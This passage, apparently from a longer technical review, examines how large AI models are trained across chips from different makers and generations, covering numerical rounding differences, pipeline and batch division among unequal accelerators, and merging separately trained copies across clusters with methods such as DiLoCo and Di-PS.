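Two types of chip rarely produce exactly the same numbers, even when they run the same program on the same data. Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round whatever doesn't fit, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a chip that keeps two decimal places might add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them in that order and rounds after each addition, it gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first and rounds only at the end, it rounds 1.008 to 1.01.

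An accelerator multiplies matrices by adding up many products, and different makers' chips do this addition differently. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, worked out how the chips add by feeding them carefully chosen numbers. The table gives their results for the 16-bit format FP16.

| Chip | Products added at once | When the running total is added | Rounding of the result |
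|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 8 | together with the products | extra digits cut off |
| Nvidia H100 and B200 | 16 | together with the products | extra digits cut off |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | together with the products | to the nearest number |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | after the products | to the nearest number |

Cutting off digits always moves a result towards zero, so the errors accumulate, while errors from rounding to the nearest number partly cancel out. In simulations of one method of multiplying matrices, the B200's error was larger than that of three generations of AMD chips and grew with the size of the matrices. Among AMD's chips, the MI210 and MI250 treat the smallest FP16 numbers (below about 0.00006) as zero, while the MI100 and MI300X keep them.

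Khattak and colleagues conclude that no software setting can make the results identical, because the differences are built into the circuits. A programmer could avoid the matrix circuits, but would give up most of the chip's speed. Buying from a single maker does not solve the problem either, as the rows for the A100 and H100 show.

Chip makers publish little about how their chips add and round numbers. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) quotes Nvidia's documentation, which calls the order of addition and the rounding "unspecified". Researchers have had to reconstruct them. *Hawkeye* (2026) did so for the A100's generation, and *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) for eleven Nvidia GPUs. Models of AMD chips matched the real chips bit for bit on millions of random inputs. Anyone building a mixed system can use such a model to check whether an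 odd result comes from a software fault or from the chip's normal behavior.

### Testing whether a model learns the same

Since exact agreement is impossible, engineers have to decide how much disagreement they will accept. Tang and colleagues first compared the operators one by one across chips, and then whole training runs. They trained a model of 20 billion parameters for 300 iterations (training steps) on each of their four chips and on an Nvidia A100, always with the same data. At every iteration they compared the loss, the measure of the model's prediction error. A chip passed if its loss differed from the A100's by less than 1.5% on average:

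(1/300) × Σ |loss on A100 − loss on the tested chip| / loss on A100 < 1.5%

All four passed. Chip A differed by 0.391%, B by 0.477%, C by 0.584% and D by 1.215%.

The test would catch a badly wrong operator, but it could miss smaller errors. Tang and colleagues write that training a large model often takes millions of iterations. In the first few hundred, the loss falls steeply on almost any working system, and a small fault may not show until much later. The average also ignores the direction of the differences, so a chip whose loss is slightly too high at every iteration can get the same score as one whose loss alternates between too high and too low, although only the first pattern is a sign of a consistent error. The researchers did not report how much two runs on A100s differ from each other, so it is hard to say how much of chip A's 0.391% is ordinary variation. The 1.5% limit is also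 fairly generous, since it allows a difference of almost 0.04 at a loss of 2.5.

*Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* offers more relevant evidence for a builder because it compares a real mixed run with runs on each maker's chips alone. For both of the small models it tested, the loss curves from these runs nearly coincided over 500 iterations. That is still a short test, and curves that look close on a graph are weaker evidence than a measured difference.

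The best large-scale evidence comes from separate training runs at Meta. Zhang and colleagues report that when tens of models were trained on both AMD and Nvidia chips, using thousands of GPUs, the training losses on the two makers' chips were within 0.3% of each other. Most of their work concerns models that recommend posts and advertisements, where Meta considers a 0.1% improvement in its main quality measure worth months of work. The result makes it likely that differences in the chips' arithmetic do no lasting harm when each run stays on one maker's chips.

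If complete copies of the model sit on different makers' chips, the copies may no longer be identical after many training steps. They receive the same summed gradients, but each chip rounds the updated parameters in its own way. Engineers can prevent this by computing each new parameter on one chip and sending it to the others. The problem does not arise if all the copies of a given layer are on the same type of chip, as in *H2*.

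Differences in arithmetic also make faulty chips harder to find. A faulty chip sometimes produces wrong numbers without crashing, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta looks for it by repeating a computation. If the results differ, Meta has all the GPUs in the server do the same work and treats the one whose result differs from all the others as faulty. This works because identical chips should produce exactly the same result. An Nvidia chip and an AMD chip may produce different results even when both work correctly, so a mixed system has to compare each chip with others of its own type.

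### Mismatched number formats

Some chips differ in the number formats they support. Most large models are trained in BF16, a 16-bit format that can hold numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸. The matrix circuits of Nvidia's V100 accept only FP16, which is more precise but only goes up to 65,504. A result of 100,000 from a newer chip would become infinity when converted to FP16 on a V100. Anyone who adds V100s to a training run must either scale the numbers to keep them small or accept much slower arithmetic on those chips.

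A newer chip can drop a format that its predecessor supported. AMD's MI300 series can multiply in TF32, a 19-bit format that some older AI models use. The MI350X has no circuits for TF32 and emulates it with three BF16 multiplications. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this was the main reason one model ran 18% slower on the MI350X than on Nvidia's B200.

The same 8-bit data can even mean different numbers on different chips. FP8, a family of 8-bit formats, exists in two encodings. In the version with more digits (E4M3), the encoding of the Open Compute Project, an industry group, goes up to 448, while the one in AMD's MI300X stops at 240. The same eight bits generally stand for half as much on the MI300X, so if a chip with the industry encoding sent it FP8 data without conversion, the program might continue with halved values and no error message. Converting the data is simple (it mostly means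 doubling a scale factor), but somebody has to know that it is necessary. An A100 has no circuits for FP8.

An FP4 number has only sixteen possible bit patterns, so a group of numbers has to share a scale factor. The industry format MXFP4 uses one factor for 32 numbers, while Nvidia's NVFP4 uses one for 16 and stores it differently. A model prepared for one format needs conversion and a new quality check before it runs on a chip built for the other.

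A mixed run is probably safest if it uses 8-bit and 4-bit formats only within one type of chip and sends 16-bit numbers between types. The 67 MB message above already assumes 16 bits. Sending 8 bits instead would halve its size but save little time, because the transfer time is only 3% to 5% of the computing time.

### When the chips stop and wait

Engineers mention hangs more readily than slow training or wrong results. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* reports that training often hung during development, with the chips stuck waiting. NVIDIA's and AMD's communication libraries, NCCL and RCCL, offer nearly the same commands, but the hangs still occurred, and the engineers spent a long time debugging to eliminate them.

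This kind of system hangs easily because an operation such as AllReduce finishes only when every chip in the group has taken part. If one chip skips an operation, or starts two in the wrong order, the others wait for data that never comes. The waiting chips report no error because they are working correctly.

Handing control to the host adds another way for this to happen. An accelerator works through a queue of tasks, but in HetCCL the host detects when a transfer has finished. The chip could therefore start the next computation before its data had arrived, so HetCCL places a marker in the queue that the chip cannot pass until the host confirms the transfer. If the confirmation never comes, the chip waits indefinitely.

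HetCCL has no mechanism of its own for recovering from such a failure. Within each group, it relies on whatever recovery the makers' libraries provide. For transfers between makers, it keeps a log that engineers can use to look for the cause afterwards.

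## Dividing one training run among unequal chips

Once different chips can exchange data and produce results that match closely enough, someone has to decide how much of the training each one does. If every chip gets an equal share, the faster ones wait for the slower ones. Dividing the work by speed reduces the waiting, but it is harder to plan because a chip's share may not fit in its memory.

### Why each pipeline stage usually has one type of chip

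Most systems use one type of chip within each pipeline stage and different types in different stages. Different types then exchange only the small messages between neighbouring stages, while the sums that data and tensor parallelism require involve only identical chips. Tang and colleagues add that a fast summing operation that works across all makers' chips would take more engineering with every new type of chip.

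Their method for *H2*, called HeteroPP, therefore never mixes types within a stage, but it lets almost everything else vary from one stage to the next. They illustrate it with a model of 18 layers on sixteen chips of one type and four of another:

| Stage | Chips | Layers | Tensor parallelism | Data-parallel copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of the first type | 8 | 2-way | 4 |
| 2 | 8 of the first type | 6 | 4-way | 2 |
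| 3 | 4 of the second type | 4 | 2-way | 2 |

### Matching the layers to the speed of the chips

Suppose a 48-layer model is split into two stages, each on one chip. For each micro-batch, the forward and backward passes together take 10 milliseconds (ms) per layer on the faster chip and 15 ms on the slower one. If each chip gets 24 layers, the faster chip takes 240 ms and the slower one 360 ms, so the pipeline completes a micro-batch only every 360 ms.

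A perfectly balanced division would give the faster chip 28.8 layers and take 288 ms. The nearest whole numbers are 29 and 19 layers, which take 290 and 285 ms. The pipeline now completes a micro-batch every 290 ms, so the same two chips do 24% more work in the same time.

Rounding to whole layers adds only 2 ms here, but it matters more in a long pipeline. Yu and colleagues give the example of a 40-layer model split into eight stages of about five layers each, where adding or removing one layer changes a stage's work by 20%. They estimate that rounding alone leaves the slowest chip 9% to 13% further behind the fastest than necessary, even if memory is unlimited.

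The speeds have to come from measurements. Li and colleagues tested Hetu v2 on a combination of Nvidia's H20 and H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. The H800's rated speed is 6.7 times the H20's, but sixteen H800s trained a 32-billion-parameter model only about three times as fast as sixteen H20s. Hetu v2 therefore assigned 23 of the model's 60 layers to each H800 stage and 7 to each H20 stage. Dividing the layers by rated speed would have given them about 26 and 4, and the H800 stages would have taken about 13% longer.

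The table shows how long a training step took, in seconds. Megatron, Nvidia's training software, divides the work evenly. HexiScale is an earlier system for unequal chips.

| Chips | Megatron | HexiScale | Hetu v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H800 | 9.54 | 10.82 | 9.82 |
| 16 H20 | 30.34 | 34.13 | 30.09 |
| 16 H800 and 16 H20 | 14.46 | 8.92 | 7.10 |
| 16 H800 and 32 H20 | 10.45 | 8.06 | 6.05 |

With Megatron, adding sixteen H20s to the H800s made each training step 52% longer, at 14.46 seconds. An even division gives the H20s half of the work, and the step took close to half of the 30.34 seconds they needed to do all of it. Even with 32 extra H20s, Megatron was slower than with the H800s alone.

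Hetu v2 ran faster with the extra chips. The two groups of sixteen chips together completed 0.141 steps per second, compared with a total of 0.138 if each group ran separately at its best measured speed. That is a throughput ratio of 1.02, so dividing the work unevenly can avoid nearly all the loss from mixing chips, at least with 32 chips from one maker.

### Why chips with more memory take the early stages

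A stage has to keep the intermediate results of each micro-batch from its forward pass until its backward pass. In a four-stage pipeline on the usual schedule, 1F1B (one forward, one backward), the first stage starts four micro-batches before the first one returns, so it holds four sets of intermediate results. The last stage can begin each backward pass right after the forward pass, so it holds only one set.

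Tang and colleagues therefore order the chip types by memory, largest first. Hetu v2's plans also start with the H20s, which are slower than the H800s but have more memory (98 GB versus 82 GB).

If a stage still doesn't have enough memory, its chips can use recomputation, which means discarding intermediate results and computing them again for the backward pass. The backward pass takes roughly twice as long as the forward pass, so repeating the whole forward pass adds about a third to the computing time.

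In the 48-layer example, suppose the faster chip runs the first stage and has enough memory for only 24 layers. Without recomputation, the slower chip has to take the other 24, and the time returns to 360 ms. With recomputation, the faster chip needs about 13.3 ms per layer instead of 10. The best division is then 25 layers on the faster chip and 23 on the slower one, which takes 345 ms and loses most of the gain. But if the two chips swap stages, the faster one holds one set of intermediate results instead of two. It may then have room for all 29 layers without recomputation, which brings the time back to 290 ms.

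ETH, the system of Yu and colleagues, recomputes selected operations rather than whole layers, preferring those that free a lot of memory for little extra computing.

### H2's formula for the length of a step

The possible divisions are far too many to test on real chips, so HeteroAuto, the planning program in *H2*, estimates how long a step would take with each one:

*T* = the largest value, over all stages *i*, of [ *b* × *C*(*i*) + *U*(*i*) + α × Σ *C*(*j*) ]

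The sum Σ covers every stage *j* other than *i*. The program looks for the division with the smallest *T*. The symbols mean:

- *T* is the estimated time for one training step.
- *b* is the number of micro-batches that pass through each copy of the model in a step.
- *C*(*i*) is the time that stage *i* needs to compute one micro-batch.
- *U*(*i*) is the time that stage *i* needs to update its parameters at the end of the step, including any summing of gradients that it could not do during the backward pass.
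- α is a number for the idle time while the pipeline fills and empties. It is 1 for the 1F1B schedule and 0 for newer schedules that avoid this idle time.

Two more formulas give *C* and *U* for a stage:

*C* = ⌈*l* / *s*⌉ × (*f* + *g* + *r* × *h*)

*U* = ⌈*l* / *s*⌉ × *u*

- *l* is the number of layers given to all chips of the stage's type, and *s* is the number of stages they form. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number.
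- *f*, *g* and *h* are the measured times for one layer's forward pass, backward pass and recomputation.
- *r* is 1 if this type of chip recomputes and 0 if it does not.
- *u* is the measured time for updating one layer.

With 16 micro-batches, and excluding the time for updates, the even division of the 48-layer model takes 16 × 360 + 240 = 6,000 ms. The division into 29 and 19 layers takes 16 × 290 + 285 = 4,925 ms. The gain is 22%, slightly less than the 24% above, because the pipeline also takes time to fill and empty.

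In this formula, the order of the stages affects *T* only by changing which chips must recompute. The formula also omits the time taken to send messages between stages, which is fair only if the messages travel while the chips are computing.

### How HeteroAuto searches

Before the search, a program measures the time and memory that one layer needs on each type of chip, at each degree of tensor parallelism. HeteroAuto then works as follows:

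1. It picks a number of data-parallel copies that divides the batch evenly, which also fixes *b*.
2. For each type of chip, starting with the one with the most memory, it picks a degree of tensor parallelism. This must be a power of two and stay within a group of chips with fast links. It also decides whether the type recomputes.
3. It works out how many stages each type forms by dividing its number of chips by the tensor parallelism and the number of copies.
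4. It distributes the layers so that all the types need about the same time, then adjusts the numbers until they add up to the whole model and fit into memory.
5. It calculates *T*, goes back to try other choices, and keeps the fastest plan.

One of the *H2* experiments used 384 chips of type A and 1,024 of type B. With 32 copies and 4-way tensor parallelism, type A would form 384 / (32 × 4) = 3 stages and type B would form 8. Each A stage could hold 8 of the 96 layers and each B stage 9 (3 × 8 + 8 × 9 = 96). A batch of 1,024 texts would give each copy 32 micro-batches of one text each.

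The program first gives all chips of a type the same settings, which keeps the search short. It then splits each type into groups of 128 chips, treats each group as its own type, and searches again with the same number of copies. This allows chips of the same type to have different settings early and late in the pipeline.

Both rounds together took 0.62 seconds for 768 chips, 5.48 for 1,024 and 12.29 for 1,408, on a single processor thread.

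### How much the division matters

Tang and colleagues tested the parts of their system by replacing them one at a time on those 1,408 chips. An iteration took 126.4% as long as with the complete system when the layers were divided evenly, 110.1% as long with the ordinary TCP transfer described earlier, and 101.8% as long when messages and computing overlapped less finely. The last increase is small, so leaving messages out of the formula does little harm when the network is good, but over TCP the formula would leave out a delay of 10%.

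The 26% is more likely due to memory than to speed, since the B chips on their own trained only 5% faster than the A chips. According to Tang and colleagues, B chips, which have 64 GB each, must recompute or use at least 8-way tensor parallelism when they train the model alone, and both slow them down. In the mixed run, the A chips, which have 96 GB each, take the early stages, so the B chips can stop recomputing and use less tensor parallelism. The researchers give the same explanation for why some of their mixed runs did more work than the same groups of chips would have done separately.

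The result comes from a single pair of chips that complement each other unusually well, because one has the memory the other lacks. Two chip types that are both short of memory would probably gain less.

### Moving idle layers out of the way

When the fastest chips don't have much more memory than the others, changing the order may not be enough. *Zorse* (Guo, Daudjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for mixed generations of Nvidia chips that keeps most of a chip's layers in the host's memory. The system cuts each stage into small groups of layers and runs all the micro-batches through one group before starting the next, so a chip has to hold only the group it is working on and the next one.

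On clusters of identical chips, the finest division reduced memory use by 40% and throughput by 20%. Copying layers to and from the host accounted for at most 3%, and most of the rest of the loss came from extra idle time in the pipeline.

The researchers tested Zorse on four H100s and sixteen A100s. The H100s are about three times as fast as the A100s but have only slightly more memory, 94 GB compared with 80 GB. The table gives the computing speed each system reached, in TFLOPS. TorchTitan is general training software, which the researchers set up by hand to give faster stages more layers.

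| Model | Zorse | TorchTitan | HexiScale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 4,371 | 4,224 | 3,193 |
| Llama 13B | 4,918 | 3,837 | 3,270 |
| Llama 33B | 5,282 | 944 | 3,064 |
| Llama 65B | 5,239 | out of memory | 2,049 |

Zorse was only 3% faster than TorchTitan on the smallest model, so its method is hardly worth using when memory is plentiful. On the largest model it was 2.6 times as fast as HexiScale, which could not assign the H100s enough layers to use them fully.

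Zorse can also mix chip types within a stage by giving each chip a different number of examples. This allows fewer, larger stages, which makes the layers easier to balance. In all three test clusters, however, the plans that Guo and colleagues describe kept each stage on one chip type. Where it can, the planner puts fast links inside stages and slow links between them, and the fast links mostly connected chips of the same type.

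Zorse orders the stages differently. Memory matters less because most of the layers are on the host, so the planner puts the chips with the fastest links to one another first. The first stage has to collect its parameters before it can compute anything, and fast links shorten that delay.

### Dividing the batch instead of the layers

A system can give the faster chips more examples instead of more layers. Each type of chip then holds at least one complete copy of the model, usually spread over its own pipeline.

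In the 48-layer example, a complete copy of the model takes 480 ms per micro-batch on the faster chip type and 720 ms on the slower. If the faster type processes 60 micro-batches of a 100-micro-batch batch and the slower processes 40, both finish in 28.8 seconds. The two-stage pipeline with 29 and 19 layers needs 29.3 seconds for the same batch. Dividing the batch is therefore faster only if summing the gradients between the two types adds less than half a second.

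The sum must also give every example the same weight. If the program averaged the gradients within each copy and then took the plain average of those two averages, an example on the slower chips would count 1.5 times as much as one on the faster chips.

ETH combines uneven batches with uneven layers. Yu and colleagues show how three systems divided a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters among 32 Ascend 910B2 chips and 32 of the slower 910B4, which has half the memory:

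- Metis, a system from 2024, made one pipeline with 24 layers on the 910B2s and 16 on the 910B4s.
- HexiScale made two identical pipelines, each with 27 layers on 910B2s and 13 on 910B4s.
- ETH gave each type a pipeline with all 40 layers. The 910B2s processed 680 of the 1,024 examples in a batch and the 910B4s 344.

The 910B2 got twice as many examples, although its rated speed is only 1.34 times as high. Its larger memory probably explains much of the difference, because it allowed micro-batches of eight examples instead of four.

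ETH divides the batch among the pipelines one micro-batch at a time, giving each micro-batch to the pipeline where it would delay the end of the step least.

Across several model sizes, training with ETH was 1.32 to 1.84 times as fast as with Metis on this pair of chips, and 1.20 to 1.40 times as fast on the more similar 910B2 and 910B3. On Nvidia's A100 and RTX 3090, it was 1.41 to 1.73 times as fast as with Metis and 1.67 to 1.95 times as fast as with HexiScale. The largest Ascend test used 1,024 chips, and the largest models in the Nvidia tests had 13 billion parameters.

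Uneven batches help most when the faster chip has too little memory for its speed. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues varied the memory available to the 910B2s. As the mismatch grew, the ratio of the slowest chip's time to the fastest chip's time rose from 1.11 to 1.87 under Metis, but only from 1.09 to 1.17 with uneven batches. A pipeline can take more examples without using more memory, because it still processes them one micro-batch after another.

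They also need a large batch. With only four examples per batch, ETH was 2% to 10% faster than the older systems. Large training runs normally use large enough batches. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had at least 251 times as many examples in each batch as layers in the model, so its developers could have divided the examples much more finely than the layers.

The main drawback is having to sum gradients across unlike pipelines. If one pipeline splits a layer across eight chips and the other across four, each chip in the first holds an eighth of the layer's gradients and each chip in the second holds a quarter, but the standard AllReduce needs pieces of equal size. Padding the smaller pieces wastes bandwidth, while sending every piece separately creates hundreds of small transfers. ETH rearranges the gradients into matching blocks, then joins the blocks that go to the same chips. This made summing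 the gradients 1.56 to 2.74 times as fast as with padding and 1.38 to 1.71 times as fast as with separate transfers.

Each of ETH's tests used chips from a single maker, so that maker's library could sum the gradients. AllReduce, the operation that does this summing, works worst of all operations between chips from different makers, so the speedups may not carry over to mixed systems. Li and colleagues also advise against relying on uneven batches alone when the links between the groups of chips are slow, because there is so much gradient data to send.

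Uneven batches are therefore the better choice for several generations of one maker's chips on a fast network, if each group has room for the whole model. Uneven layers are better for chips from different makers or chips connected by slow links. A builder who chooses uneven batches can start by giving each type of chip its own pipelines. On the A100s and RTX 3090s, this rule gave plans as fast as those from ETH's full search for two of five models. For the other three, the full search found plans that were 1.17 to 1.36 times as fast.

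### Slow stages, full memories and long searches

A single slow stage delays the whole run. In the example with 1,408 chips in 11 stages and 32 micro-batches, if every stage needs one unit of time per micro-batch, a step takes 32 + 10 = 42 units. If one stage is 10% slower than planned, the step takes 32 × 1.1 + 10 = 45.2 units. This small planning error for 128 chips reduces output by as much as losing about 100 chips.

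Such a stage can result from an outdated speed measurement, one layer too many, or a chip with little memory placed so early in the pipeline that it has to recompute. Faster communication barely helps, because the other stages still have to wait for it. An engineer can find the fault by comparing each stage's measured time per micro-batch with the *C* in the plan.

If a chip runs out of memory, the whole run stops. In Yu and colleagues' tests with the 13-billion-parameter model, HexiScale ran out of memory on 16, 32 and 48 chips. On 64 chips, it could handle texts of up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 4,096 for Metis and 8,192 for ETH. A planner should err on the high side when estimating memory use, because an overestimate only slows the run somewhat, while an underestimate can crash it. ETH's estimates were 4.9% to 7.4% too high.

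The search itself can also take too long, because every additional choice multiplies the number of possible plans. The table compares planning times.

| System | Developers | What can differ between chips | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metis | Um and colleagues | layers and parallelism of each stage | about 7,600 to 9,600 s for 64 chips |
| HexiScale | Yan and colleagues | layers and tensor parallelism of each stage | about 310 to 320 s for 64 chips |
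| Zorse | Guo and colleagues | layers, chips per stage, examples within a stage | under 180 s for up to 128 chips |
| *H2* | Tang and colleagues | layers, parallelism and recomputation | 0.6 to 12.3 s for 768 to 1,408 chips |
| Hetu v2 | Li and colleagues | layers, parallelism, chips per stage, examples per pipeline | 6.4 to 18.2 s for 32 to 48 chips |
| ETH | Yu and colleagues | entire pipelines and their shares of the batch | about 200 to 220 s for 64 chips |

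Yu and colleagues measured the times for Metis and HexiScale. Tang and colleagues quote only 600 seconds for Metis, also on 64 chips, so the model and the settings evidently matter a great deal. The search in *H2* is quick, but it considers fewer kinds of division than ETH does. None of these planners guarantees the best plan, and no published test compares the three newest, *H2*, Hetu v2 and ETH, on the same chips.

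Even Metis's planning time of 9,600 seconds (less than three hours) would be a minor delay in a run of several months if the engineers had to plan only once. The delay becomes serious on larger clusters, where the search takes much longer, and whenever a chip fails and the remaining chips need a new plan.

Li and colleagues simulated a chip failure by removing one of 32 H20s. Megatron could not use a server with seven working chips, so it continued with 24, and its step time rose from 15.97 to 20.48 seconds. Hetu v2 kept using the other 31. It kept sixteen chips in one pipeline and rearranged the other pipeline so that its second-to-last stage ran 8 layers on two chips and its last stage ran 4 layers on one. It also gave the complete pipeline 33 examples and the damaged one 31. Its step time rose from 15.87 to 17.27 seconds. Reconfiguring Hetu v2 took about 10 seconds, while restarting Megatron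 took about a minute and a half.

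## Joining separate clusters of different chips in one training run

Different types of chip are often in different buildings or cities, and the links between them are slow. Qi and colleagues measured about 10 gigabits per second between their clusters, a tenth of the speed of the network inside each cluster. Engineers can extend a single pipeline across such links, or let each cluster train its own copy of the model and merge the copies from time to time. Training separate copies needs much less communication, but it changes how the model learns.

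### Training separate copies and merging them

All clusters start with the same parameters, and each trains a complete copy on its own share of the data. After *H* steps, each cluster works out how far its parameters have moved. This accumulated change is the pseudo-gradient:

Δ = θ(start) − θ(after *H* steps)

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters. A server averages the pseudo-gradients from *N* clusters and updates the shared model:

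θ(new) = θ(old) − γ × (Δ₁ + … + Δ*ₙ*) / *N*

The number γ sets the size of the update. Every cluster then continues from the new parameters.

Suppose a parameter starts at 2.00, and two clusters move it to 1.90 and 1.80. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. If γ is 1, the new value is 1.85, the average of the two clusters' values. If γ is 0.7, the new value is 1.895.

The best-known version of this method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. It uses a γ of 0.7 and adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the next one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) reports that this gives much better models than plain averaging.

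The method suits different chips because each cluster can keep using its chip maker's libraries and its own way of splitting the model. The clusters exchange only parameters, which can go through ordinary processors and over the standard internet protocol. However, every cluster needs enough memory to train the whole model alone.

### How much traffic this saves

The table compares what one cluster would send over a link of 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) per second during 100 training steps of a model with 100 billion parameters (200 GB at two bytes each). The pipeline row uses the earlier figure of 33 GB per step, for a batch of 2 million tokens.

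| Method | Data sent in 100 steps | Sending time |
|---|---|---|
| Sum the gradients at every step | 20,000 GB | 4.4 hours |
| Send pipeline messages across one boundary | 3,300 GB | 44 minutes |
| Merge the copies once | 200 GB | 2.7 minutes |

Before any compression, merging the clusters' parameters every 100 steps cuts traffic between them a hundredfold compared with summing gradients at every step. The reduction is only fiftyfold if the clusters use four bytes for each parameter but would have used two for each gradient.

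Each cluster sends less data in total but still needs the same peak bandwidth, because it sends its whole model at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into fragments and sends them at different steps while the chips keep computing.

### When a slow cluster delivers an outdated change

If the server waits for every cluster, the fast ones sit idle. If it doesn't, a slow cluster may deliver a change computed from parameters the server has since replaced.

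Suppose the best value for a parameter is about 1.80. A slow cluster starts from 2.00 and reaches 1.85, so its pseudo-gradient is 0.15. By then, faster clusters have already moved the shared value to 1.80. Subtracting the slow cluster's 0.15 from that gives 1.65, well past the best value.

In *Di-PS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on four simulated clusters, merging the results after every 64 steps. When the clusters didn't wait for each other, speed differences of up to 10% were enough to keep training from converging, and larger differences made the problem worse.

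Their system, Di-PS, checks the pseudo-gradients before using them:

1. The server computes the overall size of each pseudo-gradient.
2. It scores each one by how many standard deviations its size lies above the recent average. If the score is more than three times the highest recent score, the server leaves that pseudo-gradient out.
3. It averages the rest, giving more weight to clusters that processed more tokens, and shrinks the result if it is too large.

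For example, if recent sizes average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest recent score is 2, the server rejects anything larger than 16. With these checks, training converged even when the clusters' speeds differed by up to 200%.

The checks measure only the size of a change, not its age or direction, so an outdated change of ordinary size still gets through. *HeLoCo* (2026) describes a method that compares directions. Some blocks of an outdated pseudo-gradient may still match the direction in which the model is currently moving while others oppose it, so the server corrects the opposing blocks and keeps the rest. An older remedy, which *HALoS* (2025) uses for comparison, gives slower clusters fewer steps so that all clusters finish at about the same time.

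Checks like these don't make a very slow cluster useful. In early small-scale experiments, Li, Chen and colleagues found that the server might never accept changes from clusters more than 100 times slower than the others.

### What Di-PS gained in tests

Di-PS stores the shared model on ordinary CPU servers, each holding some of the layers, and another server coordinates the transfers. Each cluster exchanges data directly with these servers, so a slow link doesn't hold up the other clusters the way it would in an AllReduce. After the first cluster reports, the server can wait briefly for other clusters to join the same update.

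The researchers tested Di-PS on 16 small clusters with Nvidia chips ranging from the RTX 2080 to the H800. The fastest cluster was about eight times as fast as the slowest. Across these and two sets of simulated clusters, Di-PS processed 1.27 to 4.67 times as many tokens per second as synchronous DiLoCo, in which all clusters wait for one another.

The largest gains probably come mostly from no longer making fast clusters wait for slow ones. If one cluster is eight times as fast as another and both take the same number of steps, together they do two units of work in the time they could do nine, so removing the wait alone allows a 4.5-fold gain. Giving the slow clusters fewer steps would also recover much of this time, so Di-PS would probably have a smaller advantage over a better-tuned synchronous system. Di-PS was 1.00 to 1.60 times as fast as asynchronous DiLoCo, which doesn't wait either.

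In a separate test with 2 to 16 clusters, Di-PS reached 98.3% to 98.8% of the speed the clusters would have had without communication. This throughput ratio of about 0.98 counts tokens processed, but the model may learn less from each token when its copies are merged rarely.

### The production run

Li, Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also used Di-PS to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 2.3 trillion tokens. The run took 33 days and used up to nine clusters with 10,112 accelerators in total.

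The chips are unnamed, but dividing each cluster's rated speed by its number of chips gives about 370 TFLOPS per chip in six clusters, 512 in one and 220 to 224 in the other two. The run therefore almost certainly combined at least three types of chip, though the figures don't show whether different companies made them.

The clusters exchanged parameters with the server about every two hours, over links of 10 to 25 gigabits per second. In the largest group of clusters, sending took 195 seconds, the server's update 110 and receiving 135. The total of 440 seconds is about 6% of two hours, which matches the overhead the researchers report. The other clusters needed 237 to 437 seconds.

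Separate copies also limited the damage from failures. The clusters had 41 failures, 31 of them in one newly built cluster. If every failure had stopped all nine clusters, the run would have lost about 49 hours, or 6% of its length, based on the number of failures of each kind and their average repair time. With Di-PS, the healthy clusters kept training. They could also continue when the coordinating server failed, although they couldn't merge their copies until it restarted.

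Google's team studied the same benefit in a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. With one synchronised copy of the model, the system used 40% of its capacity for useful work, even when it could continue without the failed chips. With 16 separate copies, it used 86%. The team's physical experiments used only thousands of chips.

### The cost in model quality

The copies drift apart between merges, so a longer interval reduces traffic but can slow learning. In tests with the 1-billion-parameter model, Li, Chen and colleagues found that intervals of 64 and 128 steps worked about equally well, while intervals of 256 to 2,048 steps slowed convergence. An interval of 100 steps is within the range that worked, at least for a model of that size.

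They also compared finished models on three standard tests. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, after training on 16 simulated clusters.

| Test | Gradients summed every step | Synchronous DiLoCo | Di-PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 69.4 | 68.4 | 72.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 77.1 | 73.4 | 76.1 |
| DROP (reading) | 70.3 | 64.6 | 68.2 |

Di-PS did better than ordinary training on one test and slightly worse on two. Scores this high suggest that the researchers continued training the published Qwen model instead of starting from scratch, and the pseudocode for Di-PS also begins with a pretrained model. If so, much of each score comes from earlier training, and the comparison is a weak test of the method. The 1-billion-parameter model scored between 26% and 27% on MMLU whichever method was used. Guessing gives 25%, so that test could hardly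 have detected a loss of quality.

The 100-billion-parameter model scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on all seven tests the researchers report, so the method can produce a capable model at that scale. But the two models learned from different data, and nobody trained the same model in a single cluster for comparison, so any loss of quality from the method at that scale remains unknown. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team reports quality comparable to standard training for text and image models of several sizes.

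### One pipeline across several clusters

HetAuto, a system Qi and colleagues presented at the 2026 EuroSys conference, instead extends one pipeline across the clusters and synchronises at every step. Each cluster holds only some of the model's layers, so HetAuto can also train a model too large for any one cluster.

For an 80-layer model on three clusters with 1,024 chips, the researchers count more than 10¹¹⁰ possible divisions. They reduce the number with four rules:

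- Each stage contains whole layers.
- Only pipeline messages pass between clusters.
- Each cluster holds consecutive stages.
- All stages within a cluster use the same settings for parallelism.

A program then explores the remaining plans and spends more time on the promising ones. It estimates their speed from measurements that take 8 to 20 minutes per type of chip.

HetAuto copies data through host memory but hides much of the delay. Its schedule treats the transfer between clusters as an extra pipeline stage and starts more micro-batches early, so the chips have other work while data travels. Training steps ran 1.68 to 1.84 times as fast as they did under the usual schedule. The early stages probably need more memory as a result.

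The table shows throughput relative to a baseline plan that divides the layers evenly and uses the same parallelism settings for every stage. AMP and Metis are earlier planning systems. All the systems used HetAuto's improved schedule, so the differences come only from the plans.

| Chips | AMP | Metis | HetAuto | HetAuto's planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 A100, 32 Ascend | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.19 | 2 minutes |
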